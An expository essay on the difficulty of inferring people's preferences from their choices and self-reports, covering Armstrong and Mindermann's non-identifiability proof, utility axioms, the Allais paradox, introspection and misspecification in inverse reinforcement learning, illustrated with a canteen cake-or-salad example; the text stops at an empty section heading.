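# Why human reasoning and self-report are hard to analyse formally

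## What a formal model of a person assumes

A formal model of a person is a mathematical description of how that person chooses. Economists use such models to estimate what consumers want, psychologists use them to study judgment, and AI researchers use them to build systems that act on people's behalf. The data come from behaviour and from self-report, which is what a person says about their own mental states, reasons or behaviour.

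Suppose a person has lunch at the same canteen on ten days, and each day can choose cake or salad at the same price. They choose cake on eight days and salad on two. When a colleague asks, they say they prefer salad.

Suppose a person says they want salad but takes eight slices of cake. An economist who goes by the person's choices will conclude that they want cake. A colleague who goes by what the person says will conclude that they want salad, and will attribute the cake to temptation or habit. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that the data don't supply. The economist assumes that acts follow from aims in a known way, here that people mostly take what they want. The colleague assumes that reports follow from mental states in a known way, here that people can tell what they want and say so. Much of the difficulty in analysing people formally starts when one of these assumptions is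 false.

### From acts to aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the economist's assumption a compact notation. A *policy*, π, is the full rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each act in each situation, standing for how much the agent wants it. A *planner*, p, is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The model of the person is then the pair (p, R), and it fits the person's behaviour if

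p(R) = π.

The planner includes all of the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees at most the policy π and has to infer the planner and R. At the canteen, a planner that always picks the most rewarding dish fits the record if R favours cake on the eight days and salad on the other two. A planner that gives in to sugar cravings on most days fits it just as well if R favours salad throughout. The person's aims are *identifiable* only if the data and the stated assumptions together fix them uniquely. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of the policy does not fix them uniquely. Identifying the aims also requires what they call a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a person's aim or mistake that observation alone cannot supply.

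Economics has an older way of closing the gap, *revealed preference*, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if they choose X from some menu that also contains Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference adds a consistency condition. If the person chooses X when Y is available, they must not choose Y and reject X from any menu that contains both.

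The canteen choices are already hard to fit to this model. If each lunch shows everything the person would have accepted that day, then the person accepts only cake on Monday and only salad on Thursday from the same menu, which violates the axiom. If the ten lunches together show that both dishes are acceptable, the axiom holds, but the definition makes the person indifferent between them and the analysis ignores the eight-to-two split. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often switch between them. Some of this switching follows changes in how the options are presented, so random fluctuation does not explain all of it.

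AI researchers therefore tend to use a probabilistic rule. The most common one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, is Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice c grows with the exponential of its expected *utility*, U, a number for how much the person wants the result:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their probability of choosing the better option approaches one. Suppose that the canteen user chooses cake 80% of the time in the long run. The odds are four to one, so β · [U(cake) − U(salad)] = ln 4, or about 1.39, and cake has the higher utility. Now suppose that the sight of the cake exerts a pull, b, that the person would rather not feel. The equation becomes β · [U(cake) + b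 − U(salad)] = 1.39. With β = 1 and b = 2, this model gives the same 80% rate as the first, but the utility of cake is 0.61 below that of salad.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related objection. People depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as through framing effects or loss aversion, and a model that allows only for random error will treat a consistent bias as a preference. Such a model is *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions about the person are false. Adding known biases to the model corrects only for those biases, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

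Beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. If the canteen user thinks the salad is yesterday's, eight slices of cake are weak evidence about their taste for fresh salad. The same problem arises whenever people choose an option, such as a university course, for what they expect it to bring.

Some models include a person's inner conflict. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a guest who eats the snacks on the table but hopes the host will put the refilled bowl somewhere else. The paper splits the guest into an impulsive self and a long-run self, and makes the explicit normative assumption that the long-run self's preferences are the real ones. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows how much such a model may need to assume. For the case in which the two systems conflict, it recovers a unique preference from choice probabilities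 by assuming that the analyst can already observe the person's best option. This is a modest assumption when the menu is long, but when the only options are cake and salad, knowing the best option already reveals the whole preference.

### The axioms behind utility, and a choice that breaks them

A single number for how much a person wants something makes sense only if the person's preferences hang together. The conditions are exact. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" in the person's eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives these axioms:

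- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A ≽ B, then a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p are.

For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to rank the options and number them in order. The other two axioms, continuity and independence, make the distances between the numbers meaningful. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 3/4. John von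 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the person as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we cannot use the numbers to tell whether one person wants Cardiff more than another does.

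How demanding the axioms are depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, completeness holds automatically, because the person must choose something. If it is a judgment that one thing is better than another, completeness can fail, because the person may not have made that judgment. Few people could say whether it is better for two more adults to become literate or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Transitivity has a better-known defence, which is that a person with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the same goods they started with but less money.

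Independence is the axiom people most famously break. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. Each lottery below has 100 tickets and pays out on one, drawn at random.

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

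Many people take A over B, and also D over C. Yet A and B pay the same on the last 89 tickets, and so do C and D. Independence requires the person to disregard those tickets, and without them A is the same as C, and B the same as D. In utilities, preferring A to B means that

0.11 · u($1m) > 0.10 · u($5m) + 0.01 · u($0),

and preferring D to C means the reverse. No utility function satisfies both. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports, 17 of 29 subjects (59%) showed this pattern.

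It is less clear that those 17 people made a mistake. The contradiction also depends on assuming that the subjects believe the stated probabilities and care only about how an outcome changes their wealth. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may well feel worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to pay nothing. If the analyst lists these as two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. But an analyst who could redescribe outcomes without limit could make any choice fit the axiom, which would then rule out nothing. The entry on preferences gives a similar everyday example. A dinner guest called Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would take it if there were an orange as well. Her choices about apples look inconsistent until the analyst also considers whether she would be taking the last piece of fruit.

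### From reports to mental states

Another way to learn what people prefer is to ask them. Economists and philosophers call the answers *stated preferences*, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists two weaknesses. People may not answer honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them. A more basic difficulty is deciding what kind of evidence an answer is. One can treat "I prefer salad" as another piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with access to the facts.

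*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the behavioural reading to robots that learn from people. It treats demonstrating a task, comparing two options, pushing the robot away and switching it off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, in pursuit of a reward. One model therefore covers many kinds of behaviour, but an analyst who extends it to talk also needs a planner for how people choose what to say, because the canteen user may say "salad" because it is true or because the colleague is a dietician.

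The other reading depends on how the person came by the answer. *Introspection* here means learning about one's own mind by a route that an outside observer does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) also limits the process to one's own present or very recent mental states. The time limit matters for research because nobody can answer a question such as "Why did you take the cake last Tuesday?" by introspection alone.

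*Self-inference* means working out one's own reasons as an outsider would, from one's behaviour and general beliefs about people. In the encyclopedia's example, someone concludes that they like Thai food from the fact that they keep driving across town to get it. A canteen user who reasoned this way from the ten lunches would say "cake", while one who reasoned from the belief that they are a healthy sort of person would say "salad". Either answer might sound exactly like introspection to both the speaker and the colleague.

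So a report can be accurate without introspection, as the Thai food lover's probably is. The encyclopedia also describes ways of speaking truly about one's own mind without detecting a state that was already there. The thought "I am thinking" makes itself true. A man who tells a prospective lover that he is the kind of person who sends flowers may resolve, as he says it, to become one. Someone may have learned to say "I'm in pain!" where others say "ow!". And a person may look outward, decide that going home would be good, and conclude that they want to go home. Philosophers disagree about whether these count as introspection. Two of these cases apply to the canteen. "I prefer salad" may express the judgment that salad is the better lunch, with no inspection of appetites, or it may be a resolution, in which case the colleague's question could change what the person eats at the next ten lunches.

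An inaccurate report may be a lie or a *confabulation*, which is a false account of one's own reasons or actions that one believes to be true. Promising anonymity or paying for accuracy may get a liar to tell the truth, but it should do little for a confabulator, who already believes they are telling it. Researchers therefore distinguish a person's *stated reason* for an act from its *actual cause*. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that the two often differ.

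According to *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026), cognitive scientists now use self-reports as data without taking them at face value. When a report conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain measurements, they trust the model. This rule is sensible for the steps of a visual search, for example, where the outside evidence is good. It is harder to apply to aims, because the model of the canteen user already contains an assumption about the planner, and the report may be the only evidence that the assumption is wrong.

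### Three kinds of non-compliance

People also fail to do what a model, a study or a forecast requires of them, and the consequences differ.

Someone who makes the Allais choices violates the model's independence axiom, which is the analyst's assumption and not a rule the person agreed to follow. The analyst can weaken the axiom, redescribe the outcomes or call the choices an error, and each response leads to different conclusions about what the person wants.

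A person whose preferences satisfy every axiom may still break a study's instructions. Suppose a researcher asks the canteen user to write down each lunch straight after eating it, but the person fills in all ten entries on the last evening. The diary then reflects their memory and self-image, though the researcher believes it records what they ate. Even a correct model fitted to this diary can give a wrong answer.

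Finally, a person may react to the model's prediction, which then becomes one of the causes of what they do. The canteen user might hear that they will take the cake today and take the salad to be contrary. If they always do the opposite of what they hear, no forecast announced to them can be right, although one kept from them could be right every time. More obliging people do what the forecast says and so make it come true.

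### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof shows what follows from stated assumptions for everyone who meets them. It can establish that no method can recover a certain fact from a certain kind of data, which no amount of observation could establish. Other methods are needed to find out whether real people meet the assumptions.

An experiment that randomly assigns what each participant sees can identify what caused a difference between the groups, and researchers can compare that cause with the reasons participants give. This establishes the cause of an average difference but usually leaves some doubt about any one participant. To test whether participants know more about themselves than anyone else could, the experiment also needs an *observer control*, a comparison group of outsiders who guess the participants' reasons from what is visible.

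One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens, but it shows almost nothing about how often it does. Surveys measure how often people give each answer, so a researcher who wants to know how many people eat cake, rather than how many say they do, needs an independent record such as the canteen's till receipts. Researchers can also estimate quantities like β by fitting a model to people's choices, but these estimates mean what their names suggest only if the model is correctly specified.

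Predictive models trained on large records of behaviour can show how predictable people are and which facts about them improve a forecast. Such a model approximates the policy. It could forecast all of the canteen user's lunches correctly without dividing that policy into a planner and a reward function, so we could not infer from its success whether the person wants the cake.

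## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

Suppose an observer knows what the canteen user would do on every possible menu and what each choice leads to, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must still split the known policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse this case and prove that the policy rules out no reward function.

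The proof takes one line. For any reward function R, we can define a planner p that outputs the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π and the pair fits the behaviour. R could reward salad, cake or skipping lunch, and this planner would still produce the canteen user's eight cakes and two salads. If the analyst fixes the planner first, some reward function will also fit, provided that the planner can produce the policy at all. For example, an analyst who is convinced that the canteen user always picks the worst dish can find preferences that match the ten lunches.

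The proof shows that an analyst can rule out some reward functions only by first ruling out some planners, and that behaviour gives no grounds for doing so. Nobody would accept a planner that ignores its input as an account of a real person, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

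An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants might still look for a way of acting that does tolerably well whatever the answer is. Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret* to show how little this can achieve. The regret of a policy π for a reward function R, starting from situation s, is

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

where V^π is the total reward that π can expect under R and V\* is the most that any policy could expect. They borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For every policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as the largest regret possible.

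Suppose the assistant orders lunch for the canteen user, and each of the two dishes is worth between −1 and 1 to them. An assistant that always orders cake risks a regret of 2, the largest possible, because cake could be worth −1 and the other dish 1. One that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. So without an assumption about the planner, a complete record of the person's choices gives the assistant no better guarantee than a coin toss.

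### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference does not rule out the absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and find that the absurd planners are very simple.

Three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward all produce the observed policy π. In the *indifferent* pair, the reward is zero for everything and the planner outputs π regardless, so the canteen user wants nothing and eats by fixed routine. In the *greedy* pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the act with the highest immediate reward, so the canteen user wanted cake on exactly the eight days they took it. In the *anti-greedy* pair, the reward is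 −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the act with the lowest immediate reward, so the canteen user disliked every lunch they chose and picked the worst dish each time.

All three are simple because they are easy to build from any other pair that fits. Take the pair that a sensible judge of people would choose. A short program applies its planner to its reward function and gets π. Another short program converts π into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input. Writing K for complexity, this gives

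K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, where c is the small fixed length of the conversion programs. So none of the degenerate pairs can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing the signs also produces a rival to the sensible pair, (p, R). Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program is longer only by two minus signs. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a sensible account of someone's aims from one in which they have the opposite aims and act against them.

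These results assume a programming language in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0", but only if they already knew which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, which changes little. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but an analyst can still meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

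They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but this can't be proved until someone defines "sensible" formally. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify how far the person falls short of their own aims in every situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people pay, but not how much of each price is a mistake. The argument is plausible, but little depends on it, because even if the sensible pair were as simple as any other, it would still be no simpler than its sign-reversed twin.

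### An agent with three buttons

Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the problem using an agent whose entire program is known. The agent, H, can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) on every turn. Whenever the outsider presses X, H switches to its other button. H shuts off after a set number of turns.

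The post gives three plausible reward functions for H. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of B(0) while the outsider has pressed X an even number of times, and presses of B(1) otherwise. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth turn. H presses B(0) six times, then B(1) four times. Under R(0), H scores 6 out of 10, and pressing X resembles coercive brain surgery. Under R(1), H scores 4, and pressing X resembles freeing someone from a tiresome social obligation. Under R(2), H scores 10, and pressing X changes what H enjoys.

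One commenter objects that H has no reward function, any more than a retractable pen does when a click stops it writing. On this view, only systems that predict the results of their actions and pick the best, such as chess programs, have reward functions. The reply is that many human values, especially unexamined ones, behave like H, because they shift with considerations that may or may not be relevant. The objection does point to evidence missing from behaviour, namely how the agent arrives at its choices.

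Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which evidence about a player's reasoning would reveal her aim. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with four tens, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She might want to win money and be relying on the odds, which make four tens very unlikely. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and call because his confidence suggests he has the tens. The two aims are opposite, but both lead to a call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could check whether she estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. This is easy in a program whose variables are accurately named, but in a brain the investigator would first have to establish what each state represents.

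### The cake under the Boltzmann rule

Most analysts assume a planner that is roughly rational, usually one that follows the Boltzmann rule. Under that rule, a person's choosing cake 80% of the time in the long run reveals only the product of β and the difference in appeal between the two dishes, which is ln 4, or about 1.39. That difference includes any pull b that the person would rather not feel. Every row of this table therefore produces the same 80% rate.

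| β | Pull, b | u(cake) − u(salad) | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 | strongly prefers cake, chooses erratically |
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | prefers cake |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | mildly prefers cake, chooses reliably |
| 1 | 1.89 | −0.50 | prefers salad, gives in to temptation |
| −1 | 0 | −1.39 | prefers salad, tends to pick the worse dish |

The probability of exactly eight slices in ten lunches is 30% in every row, so the record gives no reason to favour one row over another. A longer record would give a better estimate of the long-run rate, but it wouldn't help choose between the rows. Ten lunches are compatible with rates from about 44% to 97%, while ten thousand would narrow the range to within a percentage point.

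The choices alone don't even show whether the two salads were mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the economic and machine-learning traditions and shows that they reach the same formula by different routes. Economists assume that the person always makes the best choice, but that their reward includes a daily shock, such as a craving for something fresh, which the analyst can't see. If the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look random to the analyst and follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Under these assumptions, the salads were the best choices on those two days, but they count as mistakes if the same formula is read as a model of imperfect choice.

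When choices have later consequences, behaviour leaves another ambiguity in the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem for an observer who knows the choice rule, the effects of each act and the *discount factor* γ, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Even this observer can recover the reward function only up to a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Adding γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from situation s to situation s′ leaves behaviour unchanged, because the amount added on arriving in a situation cancels the discounted amount subtracted on leaving it. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer has γ and the effects of each act exactly right.

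### When the model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an analyst can get away with. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. In their framework the person has a true reward function R\* and acts by a rule g, but the analyst believes that the rule is f. The analyst therefore settles on some reward function R_h that would produce the observed behaviour under f:

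f(R_h) = g(R\*).

Skalse and Abate judge the result by two standards. The lenient one requires R_h and R\* to have the same optimal policies, while the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

A model that assumes perfectly optimal choice fails both standards if it contains any error. The Boltzmann model meets the lenient standard if the person takes every option sometimes and the best option most often, whatever the exact probabilities. It meets the strict standard only if the sole error is in β. If the pull of the cake is 1, the true utility difference is 0.39, and an analyst who ignores the pull will overstate the preference but still correctly conclude that the person wants cake. If the pull is 1.89, the person chooses the worse dish more often, and the analyst wrongly concludes that they prefer it.

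None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the effects of actions. The 2023 results left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it does not always do so. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one, so that the two have almost nothing in common.

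The potentials explain why. Suppose the canteen user's true γ is 0.90, the analyst assumes 0.89, and cake is truly better than salad by 1.39. Suppose also that a reward function matches the true one except that it adds a penalty of 890 for taking salad and a bonus of 1,000 the day after, whatever the person eats then. At γ = 0.89 the bonus is worth 890 today and cancels the penalty, so the analyst finds that this function fits the data perfectly. At the true γ the bonus is worth 900, so salad gains 10. This is more than cake's advantage of 1.39, so an assistant that maximised this reward function would order salad.

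Small errors in the observed policy can cause similar problems. With β = 1, a person who prefers cake by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers salad by 0.01 takes cake 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an analyst would need about 160,000 lunches to show with reasonable confidence that the first person's rate differs from 50%. Confusing the two people does them almost no harm at lunch. It matters more when someone uses the inferred reward function in a new setting, because a near-tie in the old setting may conceal a large difference in the new one.

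These theorems describe the worst case, and few algorithms would choose the reward function with the 890 and the 1,000 in it. An analyst can exclude such functions by restricting the candidates, but may also exclude the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate's longer synthesis (2024), cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors and better models reduced them. Work on more accurate planners is therefore worthwhile, but an analyst who doesn't have the true reward function cannot tell how close they are to the worst case.

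### People who are still learning

All of these models assume that the person already knows what they like. Somebody new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers, and a model that treats those early choices as settled preferences will misjudge what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove results about what an observer can infer while the person is still learning their own preferences.

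Suppose first only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best single option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by assuming at each step that the person wants whatever they chose last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the bound on the person's by at most 1. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward function, because a person who takes cake every day may value only cake or may value all the dishes equally.

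An observer can recover more from a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. If the observer knows β, the frequency of each choice is enough to recover the whole reward function, apart from an arbitrary zero point. For the 80/20 record, the recovered values are 0.69/β for cake and −0.69/β for salad, the same gap of (ln 4)/β as before. This is possible because the frequency of the person's less-preferred choices shows how strong the preference is. The method works only if the frequency of errors depends on the reward lost in the way the Boltzmann rule requires, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not a realistic account of people's limited rationality.

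### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. If researchers could write these assumptions down, an algorithm could use them to choose among the pairs of aims and decision methods that fit a person's behaviour.

Every method of learning from data needs assumptions, but a false assumption about preferences can be impossible to detect from behaviour. A false assumption about the weather eventually produces a bad forecast. All the planner-reward pairs that fit a complete policy, however, make identical predictions, so observing more of a person's choices can't reveal which pair is wrong.

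Shared judgments are a reasonable place to start, but they vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a finding that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky's subjects split over the Allais lotteries, and some changed their minds about which choice was rational after they were given arguments for one of the answers. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values. An algorithm trained on such judgments would partly reflect who made them and how the researcher asked for them.

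Once someone has made an assumption, they can use regret to state it more precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to define manipulation. They say an assistant *overrides* a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. In the ten-turn example, if H's true reward function is R(0), H loses four points when X is pressed, so the press counts as an override. If the true function is R(1), H instead lost six points while X was unpressed for the first six turns. The definition therefore can't be used to identify the true reward function, and whether pressing X counts as an override depends on which function is assumed.

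Under this formalism, an assistant that maximises the reward function of someone who makes mistakes gains by taking over their choices or by turning them into a perfect pursuer of that function. Failing to do so even counts as an override, because it leaves the person with avoidable regret. Most people would want some say in this, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

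### Watching the person somewhere else

Another response is to run experiments, which works well if the observer knows the planner. In an earlier result that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh show that watching an optimal agent in sufficiently varied environments determines its reward function, apart from the scale's zero and unit.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the idea to social motives. It divides each agent's reward into an intrinsic part and a level of altruism, and studies whether an observer can separate the two by watching behaviour. The ambiguity remains if the observer sees each agent in only one group, even if they know how altruistic everyone is. Seeing the agents in several groups can resolve the ambiguity, and under the same conditions, not knowing the levels of altruism adds none.

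The canteen could run an experiment by moving the cake out of sight behind the counter. Suppose the person then chooses cake 38% of the time instead of 80%. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.50, so, with β at 1, seeing the cake was worth 1.89. This rules out any account in which visibility makes no difference. It also gives a measurement of b, which we could not get by observing any number of ordinary lunches.

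This has not shown that b is a bias. The person may enjoy food more when it looks good, in which case the 1.89 belongs in the utility of the visible cake, or they may dislike having to ask for the hidden one. More experiments could separate these effects, but someone would still have to decide which of them count towards what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already allows for this reply, because it assumes the observer knows the person's policy, including what they would do with the cake in every possible place.

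### Learning the planner from tasks with known aims

If the difficulty is having two unknowns, researchers can start with tasks where they know one of them, the reward function. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect examples of behaviour together with the reward function behind each one, and train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network turns several recordings of behaviour into a numerical summary of the task. Another part uses this summary to predict the reward in a given situation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the gap between predicted and known rewards.

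The method needs no theory of how people plan. The behaviour may be clumsy or a gesture that only signals a goal. Schwarzer and colleagues report near-perfect scores on an existing test of inference from imperfect behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The researchers also prove that, with enough data, its predictions become as good as any method could achieve on average.

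That guarantee is weaker than identification. Suppose that among the training examples in which people chose cake 80% of the time, half came from people who preferred cake by 1.39 and half from people who preferred salad by 0.50. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn to predict the average, a preference for cake of about 0.45, which nobody in the group has.

The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. A researcher can pay participants for points in a game and treat the points as their reward, but people may plan differently outside the game, such as over lunch. The researcher also assumes that participants care about the points and not about finishing early or pleasing the experimenter. This normative assumption enters through the training labels, as it does, less visibly, in reward models trained on human ratings.

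Analysts can also assume they know what a person wants and infer the person's beliefs from their choices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) does this in its reanalysis of experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample had come from. It treats the reward for a correct answer as known and recovers each person's beliefs about the probabilities, so it can detect when someone misjudges the odds. If the analyst did not know whether the subject wanted to be right, a strange choice might reflect either a strange belief or a strange aim.

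### Estimating aims and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats both an agent's preferences and the way it makes decisions as unknown. The study concerns language models that make a series of decisions with a partner, but its statistical method isn't specific to them. One set of parameters describes the agent's utilities, and another describes how it chooses: its discount factor, its precision, its tendency to repeat itself, how often it plans only one step ahead, and how often its attention lapses. Bayesian inference finds the combinations that make the observed choices likely.

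This method can work when different errors affect behaviour in different ways. Repetition shows up in the order of the choices, so a canteen user who takes cake by habit will take it more often after a cake day than after a salad day. The effect of short-sighted planning on behaviour depends on how many rounds remain. The method also carries its uncertainty about errors into its estimates of preferences, which is better than fixing the errors in advance and reporting the preferences as if they were certain.

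When two causes would produce the same behaviour, analysts who apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same infinite data can still disagree because they started with different assumptions. Let d be the true utility difference and b the constant bias towards the cake. With β = 1, an analyst can learn only that d + b = 1.39, even from an endless record of choices. An analyst who initially expects both to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 1 each, will estimate d at 0.69 and the probability that the person prefers salad at 16%. An analyst who thinks large biases are more common, and gives b a standard deviation of 2, will estimate d at 0.28 and that probability at 38%.

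### Deciding without identifying the reward

Often the analyst needs only something that depends on the reward function, not the function itself. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function compatible with the evidence and assumptions. Most existing methods pick one member arbitrarily and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest. They call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the purpose at hand.

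In the canteen example, suppose the analyst accepts that β is 1 and that the pull of the cake lies between 0 and 1.89. The utility difference then lies between 1.39 in favour of cake and 0.50 in favour of salad. If the assistant always orders salad, the person could lose up to 1.39 in utility, and if it always orders cake, up to 0.50. Ordering cake about 74% of the time limits the expected loss to 0.37 in either case. This limit is useful, but it depends on the ceiling of 1.89. Without any limit on the planner, the feasible set contains every reward function, and the assistant can do no better than toss a coin.

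How useful the record of a person's lunches is depends on what the assistant has to do. If it only has to reproduce the person's usual pattern, it can copy their policy and do exactly as well as the person under every reward function. If it has to improve on that pattern, the same record may be almost useless.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider whether an observer can predict what an agent will do in new conditions. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent pursues it optimally and has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the original setting. Even then, the observer may not be able to predict the agent's choices elsewhere, because the observer doesn't know the agent's model of how the world works.

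Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug keeps at a good level. Let Z = 1 mean good blood pressure and Y = 1 a good outcome. The observer can be certain that the system will reject treatment 0 only if

P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) > 1,

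where P₁ and P₀ are the observed proportions among patients who received each treatment. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.2. The system may rate treatment 1 up to 0.8 better than treatment 0 or up to 0.4 worse, so the observer can exclude neither choice. If good blood pressure had been common in the original data and the proportions had been 0.8 and 0.6, the system would have to rate treatment 1 at least 0.4 higher. The observer could then predict its choice without knowing anything more about its model of the world. Conditions that were already common in the old setting are the ones where such predictions can succeed.

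Rawat and Rust distinguish models that summarise behaviour from models that try to recover the preferences behind it. A model that summarises behaviour can forecast the effect of a tax, without recovering preferences, if the tax has varied enough in the past. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so analysts cannot forecast the effect of a much lower tax from past records alone. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise more revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off. If Denmark made these changes, analysts could test the first two predictions against tax receipts and emissions data. Sales figures could not fully test the third, because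 it depends on the assumption that people's car purchases show what they want.

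## People who learn what has been predicted of them: proofs and experiments

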